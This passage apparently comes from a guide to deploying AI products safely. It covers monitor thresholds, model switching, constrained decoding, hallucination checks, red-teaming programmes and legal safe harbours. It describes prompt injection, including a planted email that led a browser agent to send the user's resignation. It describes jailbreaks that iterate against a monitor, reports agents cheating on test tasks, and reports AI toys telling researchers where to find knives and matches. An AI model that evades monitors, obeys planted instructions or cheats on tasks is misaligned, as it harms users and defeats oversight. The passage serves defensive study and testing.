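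In another of Gao's tests, an agent used business software through a web browser. The calibration data contained only 23 independent kinds of safe task, too few for the procedure to set a threshold for either a 5% or a 10% target. Without a threshold it could not raise an alarm, so its record of zero false alarms was not evidence of accuracy.

The limit on missed detections holds only for attacks like those in the calibration data, and an attacker can keep changing a request until it scores as safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that its monitoring system caught 80.6% of the examples in a difficult cybersecurity test set. Yet in every round of testing, the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests, often within hours. Unlike real attackers, the testers could see the monitor's reasoning and labels. OpenAI worked to block the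 reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Recalibrating the threshold on recent conversations helps with gradual change. However, once a monitor starts interrupting replies, the company can't see how those replies would have ended, so it can't easily tell which alarms were false. Running a new threshold in shadow deployment, where the monitor logs alarms without interrupting replies, avoids this problem.

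### Matching the response to the evidence

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after one. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged reply is harmful, $b$ the benefit of stopping a harmful reply, and $c$ the cost of interrupting a good one. Acting is worthwhile when $pb > (1-p)c$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If stopping a harmful reply does 99 units of good and briefly delaying a harmless one does 1 unit of harm, the product should pause whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1%. If a false alarm would instead destroy an afternoon's work, a loss of 33 units, the product should respond only when the chance exceeds 25%. A product can therefore have several thresholds, with more severe responses requiring stronger evidence.

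A pause is among the mildest responses. In GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, which OpenAI released in July 2026, a probe can pause the text while a second check examines it. The text resumes if the second check finds no harm. Otherwise the user sees "This content can't be shown", according to an OpenAI help page. After many flagged requests from an account, OpenAI may temporarily apply the extra check to everything the account sends to these models, including questions unrelated to biology or cybersecurity.

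Stopping the reply for good is more disruptive, especially partway through. Anthropic's guide *Refusals and fallback* tells software developers to discard any partial answer, though they still pay for the text produced. If the reply stops before producing any text, Anthropic charges only in categories where it measures few false alarms, which include biology but not cybersecurity. Discarding text doesn't undo actions an agent has already taken. If the shop's assistant stops after sending a refund but before confirming it, the customer may ask for the money again.

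The product can instead discard the reply and have the same model write another. The user waits longer, and the classifier may miss a harmful reply on any new attempt. If a model keeps producing harmful replies and the classifier misses 10% of them, the chance that one gets through within five attempts is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, assuming independent errors. Regeneration therefore suits occasional slips, such as a swear word, better than requests that reliably produce harmful answers.

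### Switching to another model

Anthropic often sends a flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that risky cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5 or 5.5 may go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same alarm, because the flagged request is still in the conversation. The classifiers that flag requests also check files and search results, so a user can lose the better model because of text somebody else wrote. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or choose a weaker model.

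When a flagged question goes to a weaker model, the user still gets an answer, so a company can accept more false alarms than it could with refusals. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In Anthropic's tests, an August 2026 update reduced the number of questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting Fable 5 answer more everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for much professional biology.

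Users object more strongly when they can't see that they have been switched to another model. In September 2025, OpenAI began moving emotional or sensitive messages in ChatGPT to models it considered better at handling them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the change applied message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Paying subscribers complained of "silent overrides" and could not turn the feature off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. Anthropic faced a similar backlash in June 2026 over limits on Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objecting to losing access "in an under the table fashion".

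OpenAI has since changed how it handles cybersecurity requests. *Cyber Safety* describes how the company automatically sent high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.6, the company offers a button to retry on a weaker model and promises that this control won't switch models silently.

A model that is safer for one problem may be the wrong choice for another. OpenAI first planned to send people in acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which follow safety guidelines more consistently (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). By October, it was moving some of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant so that people would get a helpful answer sooner (OpenAI, 2025).

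### Bringing in help, or ending the conversation

Showing a crisis line does little harm if the alarm is false. A novelist working on a sad scene may find it irritating but can keep writing. Voice products have to fit such messages into speech. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a system that can steer or interrupt the spoken reply, play a safety message, or show support resources as on-screen text. In higher-risk cases, the system can end the call.

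For agents, the product can ask the user to confirm an action. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for unauthorised behaviour by the model itself. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. Through the API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this can interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. Confirmation can catch an agent that exceeds its instructions, but it doesn't protect against a user who wants the harmful action.

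Handing the conversation to a person adds judgment that the classifier lacks, but it takes staff and time. In a service with a million safe conversations a day, a 1% false alarm rate would produce 10,000 unnecessary handovers a day. At five minutes each, they would fill about 104 eight-hour shifts. The person may also be someone the user knows. In 2025 OpenAI announced that parents with linked accounts would get a notification when ChatGPT detected that their teenager was in acute distress. A false alarm would expose something private, and the company couldn't take it back.

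Of the possible responses to a false alarm, ending the chat harms the user most, because someone in crisis may lose the only conversation they are having. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats, it told the models not to do so if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Claude may end a chat only after repeated attempts to redirect an abusive conversation have failed, or when the user asks. Any user, including an abusive one, can then start a new chat at once or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so little work is lost.

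## Catching false, malformed and unauthorised outputs

A reply can be polite, pass every safety classifier and still be wrong. Suppose a customer asks an airline's booking assistant for the price of Friday's flight to Lisbon, which costs €420. The assistant sends the website this record, and the website turns it into an offer:

`{"flight": 212, "day": "Friday", "fare": 240}`

An output like this can be invalid in four ways:

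- It can break the required format. This record doesn't, but if the assistant had written "about €240" where the website expects a number, the page could not have shown the offer.
- It can contradict its sources. The assistant may have looked up a fare table that said €420 and written 240 anyway.
- It can be false. If the table was out of date and said €240, the record would match its source and the price would still be wrong.
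- It can promise or do something the business doesn't allow. If the assistant goes on to sell a ticket for €240, it has set a fare, which only the airline's pricing system may do.

Air Canada had to pay compensation for a similar mistake. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's policy, which didn't allow such claims. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt brought a small claim in British Columbia.

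In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

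The case is an early indication of who is responsible for a chatbot's false statement, but it has limits as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. Air Canada also told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so we don't know whether a model composed the answer or a person wrote it in advance. Because the claim was for negligence, a company that could show that it had checked its chatbot carefully might have a better defence.

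### Forcing the right format

Software can largely prevent a broken format. The developer writes a schema, a formal description of the fields a record must contain and the kind of value each one takes. Constrained decoding then enforces the schema while the model writes. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe it as a loop:

1. A program works out which part of the schema the text has reached.
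2. It lists the tokens that could come next without breaking the schema. After `"fare":`, for example, it might allow only digits.
3. The model computes its usual probabilities, and the program sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. The program draws one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and starts again.

If $\pi(z)$ is the model's probability for token $z$ and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

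$$q(z) = \frac{\pi(z)}{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \sum_{a \in A} \pi(a)$$

Suppose the model gives the euro sign a probability of 0.7, "4" a probability of 0.2 and "2" a probability of 0.1. The program excludes the euro sign, so $\alpha$ is 0.3, and the probabilities of "4" and "2" rise to 0.67 and 0.33. The record will certainly contain a number, but because the schema permits 240 as well as 420, one customer in three will see a fare that starts with the wrong digit.

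*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small open models on 14 tasks, with and without constraining their outputs to a schema. Between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs fitted the schema without the constraints, and all of them did with the constraints. The constraints also removed some errors in content, such as prices written as text instead of numbers, but other errors remained. One model had to search the web and send an email but only searched, and this fitted the schema because it required just one action. Another model sent the email with the text "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

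The effect on speed depends on the software. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and usually slowed generation by 2% to 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average to prepare a schema, and 19.5 seconds for the most complex one. Geng and colleagues found that a third program, Guidance, more than halved the time per token in some tests because it could skip ahead through parts of the record. In their tests, the best program also handled twice as many real schemas as the worst, so a developer has to check that the chosen program supports every rule in the schema.

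Forcing a format can also make the content worse. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solving $3(2x-1) = 81$. The correct answer is 14, but a model that had to start its record immediately answered 27, the intermediate value of $2x-1$. If the model gives the tokens allowed at a step a total probability of $\alpha$, enforcing the format distorts that step by $\log(1/\alpha)$. A small $\alpha$ therefore means the program is pushing the model into text it would rarely have written. The researchers propose letting the model write a free draft first, then fill in the record with the draft in view. This raised a small model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 15.2% to 39.0%.

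Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found that constraints improved accuracy by up to 4%. The two results are compatible if the harm depends on how low a probability the model assigns to the required format. Reddy and colleagues found that drafting gave the smallest models the largest relative gains.

### Checking claims against documents

A grounding check tests only whether the documents the assistant looked up support its reply. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) adopts this narrow definition so that a reviewer can verify each claim from the documents alone. The check could catch the €240 fare if the table said €420, but it would pass that fare if the table was out of date and still said €240.

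*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes a check that splits an answer into single factual claims and uses a language model to estimate the probability that the source supports each one. Any claim below 50% counts as unsupported. Against human labels for 6,921 claims, the check caught 86% of the unsupported ones, but only 40% of its flags were correct. The claims came from answers that another detector had already flagged, and 17% of the claims were unsupported. In ordinary traffic, where unsupported claims are rarer, an even smaller share of the flags would be correct.

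A full check by a second model can also take longer than a customer will wait. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) proposes a faster check that uses the model's own activations. The check averages the activations over the answer and measures how far that average is from a numerical summary of the documents. The table compares it with other methods on medical questions answered by Llama 3 8B. AUC is the chance that a check rates a randomly chosen unsupported answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

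| Method | AUC | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-4o whether the evidence supports the answer | 0.948 | about 5.3 seconds |
| Comparing the answer with ten more from the same model | 0.871 | about 28.5 seconds |
| Using the model's confidence in its own words | 0.722 | none added |
| LatentAudit | 0.942 | 0.77 milliseconds |

These conditions were easier than real use. The researchers made the unsupported cases by swapping in documents that contradicted the answer, and half of all cases were unsupported. Answers with partial support were harder to catch. With one model, the AUC for these answers fell to 0.82 on questions that required combining several facts. A wrong fare could easily have partial support, for instance if the table lists €240 but for Thursday. Like a probe, the method requires access to the model's activations.

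Grounding scores can also mislead in other ways. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a faithfulness score of 0.978 for a system that received no documents. The scoring tool checked for claims that contradicted the documents, and there were no documents to contradict.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial products that answer from a customer's documents. About 2% of answers were wrong even though the product had returned sources. Questions the documents couldn't answer caused the most errors. Products answered these questions from the model's memory between 0% and 98% of the time, depending on how they were set to choose between answering and declining. A booking assistant should therefore say when it finds no fare, and its developer should test that it does.

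### Catching invented details during generation

Some detectors look for false statements without checking them against any documents. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. To produce training labels, they had Claude search the web for each detail in thousands of long answers. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.90 on Llama 3.3 70B and caught about 70% of invented details at a 10% false alarm rate.

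That isn't accurate enough to stop replies automatically. When the researchers halted any answer with a high score and replaced it with "I don't know", they couldn't meaningfully reduce false answers without also losing about half of the correct ones. The probe is also designed to flag things that don't exist. In the booking example, the flight, the day and perhaps even the €240 fare are real, and only the connection between them is wrong. Obeso and colleagues say their method doesn't specifically target such errors, or contradictions of supplied documents.

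A detector doesn't always need the whole answer. In a test on difficult exam questions, *DRIFT* (2026) found that a detector's AUC was only 4.9 percentage points higher with the whole answer than with the first 5% of it.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes small separate models trained to mark errors in mathematical reasoning. The smallest (0.6 billion parameters) located errors better than a general reasoning model (32 billion). On one set of problems it scored 64 against the larger model's 55, on a scale that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. However, it wrongly marked about 5% of tokens in correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for the larger model. A product that blocked every answer containing a marked token would therefore block many correct answers.

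### Fixed rules outside the model

The airline's database contains the correct fare, so the airline doesn't need to estimate it. If the assistant tries to sell the ticket for €240 through the booking software, a separate program can look up the fare, find that it is €420 and refuse the sale. The outcome doesn't depend on how the customer worded the request or how the model interpreted it.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) examined the written requirements in three agent test environments and found that fixed rules could enforce 74% of them. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly of the values in a tool call. Instructions in the prompt were much less reliable. In τ²-bench, a customer-service test, GPT-4o broke at least one requirement in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%. Newer models may follow instructions more reliably, but a correct rule stops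 every violation it covers.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a strict version of such a program. It allows a tool call only if a rule permits that kind of action, the call meets every requirement, no prohibition applies, and all the data needed for the decision is present, so a sale doesn't go ahead if the fare is missing from the database. The facts come from the company's records, so a customer can't get a discount by writing that a manager approved it. The customer's confirmation can be used only once and only for the exact purchase shown.

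On τ²-bench, five small and medium-sized models carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the program and none with it. Their task success rate fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second test, the program let agents read records but change nothing. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required making changes.

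These checks take little time. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) cites a median delay of 53 milliseconds for a similar system, the Open Agent Passport.

Somebody has to turn the company's policy into rules, and mistakes in that step can be hard to see. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) had a model write 16 rules from τ²-bench's airline policy, which warns that the booking software doesn't check the rules on cancellation. The model's rules gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 test cases. But *NOMOS* (2026), which also converts written policies into rules, found that most of its rules were defective when its automatic checks on them were switched off. It also runs the rules on past tasks that agents completed correctly, to see which legitimate calls the rules would have refused.

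Other rules depend on what was said, such as whether the customer agreed to a fee. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a model read the conversation before each change to a booking and send back a correction if it blocks the change. This covers more kinds of rule, but the model can misread the conversation.

Systems need to check spending limits before money is spent. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their computing budgets, found that several common safeguards check only after a call has been sent, so one excessive call per session gets through. It recommends one limit inside each agent's software and another at the provider.

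All these rules act on tool calls, so they wouldn't have stopped the Air Canada chatbot, which only produced text. To guard against wrong prices in conversation, a developer can have the model write a placeholder for the fare, which ordinary software then fills from the database. The model can't mistype the fare this way, but it can still request the fare for the wrong flight.

### Right once and right every time

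Most tests ask a model each question once. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often models get easy questions right every time. Their 544 questions include counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each made up of one question and three close variants, and every model answered every question six times. If it was right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

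$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A model that fails one of six tries has an ordinary score of 83% but scores only 5/15, or 33%, on this measure. Multiplying the results for all four questions in a family gives the chance that 16 tries in a row would succeed.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, at 92.4%. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

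This gap matters for a live product because thousands of customers ask the same thing in slightly different words. A developer who asks for Friday's fare once and sees €420 learns little about what the next customer will see. A booking also takes several steps. If it takes ten, and each independently succeeds 97% of the time, the whole booking succeeds only 74% of the time.

The exam doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that had already made some model fail and allowed no tools. Errors in visual perception, which a text-only booking assistant wouldn't make, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Human testers also made mistakes. They got 91% of the original questions right, and nobody measured how often they would succeed 16 times in a row.

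### What to do when a check fails

A product that blocks a reply still has to give the customer something. It can retry, give a narrower answer, show a scripted message or bring in a person, usually in that order, because the later options answer less of the question or cost more.

A retry works better if the model is told what was wrong. Sankar and colleagues found that agents recovered from 48 refusals when given the broken rule and a hint, compared with 34 when told only that the call had failed. For some refusals, the software could work out a permitted value itself. For example, it could cut a proposed spend of 70 to 40 when only 40 remained in the budget. It found a permitted change for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value, typically in 2 milliseconds. Correcting a fare this way is safe only if the customer sees the new price before paying.

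Retries also take time. The products in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* had median response times of 7 to 12 seconds, so a second attempt could double the wait.

An assistant can narrow its answer to what the sources support. For example, it might give a flight's departure time and leave out the fare. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared deleting unsupported claims with rewriting them. Deletion removed more unsupported content but kept only 64% of the text, while rewriting kept 80%. Both methods can make good answers worse, since the system also edited 83.5% of the answers that had contained no error. A third method, replacing a claim with a sentence from the source, once swapped a statement about a restaurant's atmosphere for one about its menu.

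Scripted text is less helpful but predictable, because a person can write and approve a line such as "I can't confirm that fare, but the booking page shows the current price" before any customer sees it. Older products used scripted text in this way for phone menus and game dialogue.

A company will usually want to keep its staff for cases the other steps can't settle. But if the assistant has already sold the ticket for €240, the case should go straight to someone who can read the trace and decide whether to honour the price.

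## Red-teaming a system that is already in use

A check catches only the kinds of fault its designers thought of. To find others, companies use red-teaming, in which testers, human or automated, deliberately try to make a system fail. Much of this happens before release, but some faults exist only in the finished product. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the Miko 3, a toy robot with a chatbot inside. When a researcher said "Hey Miko, dance", the robot misheard its name as "CS GO", the short title of a shooting game meant for players aged 17 and over, and explained a move from the game. It did this with several researchers, even with the user's age set to 5. A tester who typed questions into the language model would not have found the fault, because it began in the speech recognition.

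The surrounding software also determines how much damage a failure does. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can change a database.

Test results also go out of date, because attackers share methods that work and deployers rewrite prompts, add tools and switch models. Owners of Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, could choose the model themselves. The toy ran OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but Murray and colleagues got its most detailed instructions for lighting a match after switching it to a model from Mistral.

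### How a programme runs

Suppose the online shop with the refund assistant hires outside testers. A typical programme would go like this:

1. The shop sets the scope. Testers may try to get refunds they aren't owed or to read another customer's order, but they may not attack the payment company or contact real customers.
2. It creates test accounts with invented orders and play money. These go through the same filters as real accounts, but the logs mark them so that staff don't mistake a tester for a thief or count the attempts in the shop's failure rate.
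3. It writes target questions or tasks, such as getting €64 back for a lamp that arrived intact. If every tester has the same targets, the shop can compare one round with the next.
4. It writes a severity rubric. A rude reply might rank low, a single undeserved refund medium, and a method that works on any order critical.
5. Testers send in the whole conversation. Staff try to reproduce the failure and pay according to its severity.
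6. The tester keeps the method private until the shop has fixed the fault or an agreed deadline has passed.
7. Engineers fix the cause, and the tester tries again with variations.

A bug bounty opens such a programme to outsiders, and its rules affect what they look for. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first tester who could get answers to ten biology questions with one jailbreak. It selected the testers and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. Google's AI bounty, launched that October, offered a standard reward of up to $20,000 for attacks that make a product take harmful actions. It excluded jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text, which Google wanted users to report through the product itself. A fall in bounty reports at Google would therefore be weak evidence of how often its chatbot produces such text.

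### Keeping every failure as a test

Once staff confirm a failure, they can turn it into a regression test, which they rerun before every later change to check that the fault hasn't come back. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list such tests among the defences against further training that weakens a model's safeguards.

For the shop, the test would contain the conversation up to the point of failure, the order data, the system prompt and the version of every component. It would also need a pass condition. "No refund without a recorded fault" works better than a list of forbidden phrases, because the assistant could word the same mistake in many ways.

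One clean run of a stored failure proves little. Engineers need 59 in a row to be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 5%. Testing 500 stored failures this way takes 29,500 replies for every release, so a company will probably run its most serious cases often and the rest less often.

Engineers can also make the model pass the test without fixing the underlying fault. If they train it on the exact conversation that failed, it may learn to refuse only that conversation. They should keep some variations of the conversation out of training and use them only for testing. Each case also needs a harmless counterpart, such as a refund request from a customer whose lamp really did arrive broken. Otherwise, the model could pass by refusing every refund.

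### Measures and incentives

The usual measure of a system's resistance is its attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. Suppose testers try each of 100 targets ten times and succeed in 50 of the 1,000 attempts, a rate of 5%. The system may have failed every time on five targets and withstood every attack on the other 95, or it may have failed once on each of 50 targets. A report should give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of targets on which at least one attempt succeeded.

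A second measure is the number of distinct vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts. The final version of Anthropic's weapons safeguard had about 0.005. The number of attempts is easy to inflate. If automated software sends every failed attack twice, the rate halves but the system is no safer.

The number of hours testers work before finding the first fault measures effort instead, although an expert may find in one hour what would take a beginner a hundred. When nobody finds anything, the rule of three applies again. After 300 hours without a discovery, testers of the same skill might still find a fault every 100 hours on average.

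Payment can distort all three measures. Paying only for the first complete jailbreak gives testers a reason to withhold partial findings until they have a complete one, while paying for every report gives them a reason to split one fault across several reports. The company that pays also usually decides how severe a fault is, and a lower grade saves it money. A security team judged by how few faults remain can improve its record by testing less.

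### Automated attackers and government testers

Human testers are slow and expensive, so OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The agent reads web pages and email and can click and type for the user. Its main weakness is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker drafts an attack and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would respond, including its reasoning. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI trained the attacker by rewarding it for attacks that succeed.

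The attacker found a new class of attacks, some of which led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and shipped the update to all Atlas users. It did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the agent became. It also did not say how long the fix took. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over real ones because it can see reasoning that the company hides from users. But an agent trained against one attacker may learn to resist only that attacker's methods, so a fair retest would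 need attacks from another source. OpenAI doesn't expect to ever fully solve prompt injection. The browser company Brave has warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to it, according to Fortune (2025).

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. It found two new security faults. Combined with a way of hijacking the agent, these faults let testers take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed both faults within one business day. Jailbreaks, like those the UK's AI Security Institute kept finding in GPT-5.6, take longer to fix because there is usually no single faulty line of code to correct.

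### Agents that cheat

Agents can also misbehave when nobody is attacking them. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 test scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

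These gaps are large enough to matter to a deployer choosing a model, but the percentages aren't failure rates for everyday work, where most tasks may offer no tempting shortcut. If one real task in 100 offered one, and an agent took it 4.1% of the time, the agent would cheat on about one task in 2,400. The rate could be far higher for a deployer whose tasks often reward shortcuts.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a problem concentrated in one of them. If each scenario had the same number of runs, an agent could reach 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A business whose work resembled that scenario would have a serious problem with the model at the top of the table. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

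Other testers have found cheating too, but their figures aren't comparable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AISI, reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tasks, models had to find hidden strings in simulated computer systems. All five models tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In its study of agent tests, NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating, but cautioned that its software might have missed others. It described its figures as detections by that software, not an absolute claim about any model.

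### Testers who pose as customers

Outsiders who have no arrangement with the company can still test a product by buying it. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys for a total of $494. One could not stay connected to the internet. The researchers tested the other three on inappropriate content, features that encourage children to keep playing, privacy and parental controls. If a toy had an age setting, they reported the answers it gave when set to age 5.

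They asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and during sessions of ten minutes to an hour. Early on, all three toys tended to dodge mature topics or refer the child to an adult. In longer sessions, Kumma discussed sex explicitly and brought up new sexual topics itself. Asking each question once in a fresh conversation would have missed the worst of this. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

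Kumma also told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. Miko 3 and Curio's toy rocket, Grok (no relation to xAI's chatbot), refused most questions of this kind, though Miko 3 did suggest where matches and plastic bags might be. Another problem with Miko 3 was that it replied that it "would feel very sad" when a researcher asked how it would feel if the user left.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask about sex the way they did, and that the toys gave different answers to the same question. Their test proves that the failures were possible but doesn't show how many children encountered them. Similarly, Common Sense Media (2026) found 27% of AI toy outputs in its own tests inappropriate for children, but that share depends on what the testers chose to ask.

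Within about a week of the report's publication on 13 November, OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). OpenAI had told the researchers that it monitors its services for violations, but it announced the suspension only after they published their findings.

FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys. Must Share News' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* reported that by 25 November the company was bringing them back after what it called "a full week of rigorous review". PIRG researcher R.J. Cross told Futurism in *Bear Market* that a week seemed "on the short side". Must Share News also reported that the bear had moved to ByteDance's Coze service, but neither OpenAI nor FoloToy would tell Futurism whether the toymaker had regained access to OpenAI's models.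 A later improvement might therefore have come from a different model, better filters or both.

PIRG has since tested Kumma twice. In December 2025 it found that the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

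Another toymaker's fix failed. Alilo had promised a detailed review after its plastic bunny gave sexually explicit answers in 2025. A year later, the bunny gave such answers again and also told researchers where to find bleach and knives. A toy panda from GoLabs, one of seven toys in the 2026 tests, had similar faults. Both toys' safeguards weakened as conversations went on.

In early December 2026, Amazon removed dozens of toys that PIRG and NBC News had identified in their tests, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents*. Amazon now requires advance approval for brands that sell AI toys. The removals were not limited to the worst performers. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reported that they included toys from Miko, which said PIRG's latest report had credited it with the most consistent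 safeguards.

### Legal risk and safe harbours

Buying a toy and talking to it is close to ordinary use, so PIRG's toy tests carried little obvious legal risk. Other kinds of testing carry more. In 2026 PIRG researchers signed up with AI companies as toy developers and built teddy bear chatbots in 15 minutes. Da Costa reports in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that the major companies required only an email address and a credit card. A tester who signs up this way normally accepts terms that forbid getting around safeguards. If the tester breaks them, the company can close the account, which may end the research, or sue for breach of contract.

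In the United States, a tester may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover a tester who is checking whether a system gives children bad advice, rather than looking for a security flaw.

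*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend their accounts for such work. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many companies, published a similar commitment for companies to adopt. Because these commitments are voluntary, they protect researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have made them.

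The main objection is that a researcher's jailbreak attempts look the same in the logs as an attacker's, so anyone whose account was suspended could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. Advance vetting makes abuse harder, but it would work badly for tests like PIRG's, because a company that knows which accounts belong to testers could treat them differently from ordinary customers. An appeal doesn't interfere with the test, but the researcher may lose access for weeks while waiting for a decision. The case for vetting is stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as weapons advice, where a successful jailbreak could itself do harm.

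## Testing a new model on recorded conversations and releasing it in stages

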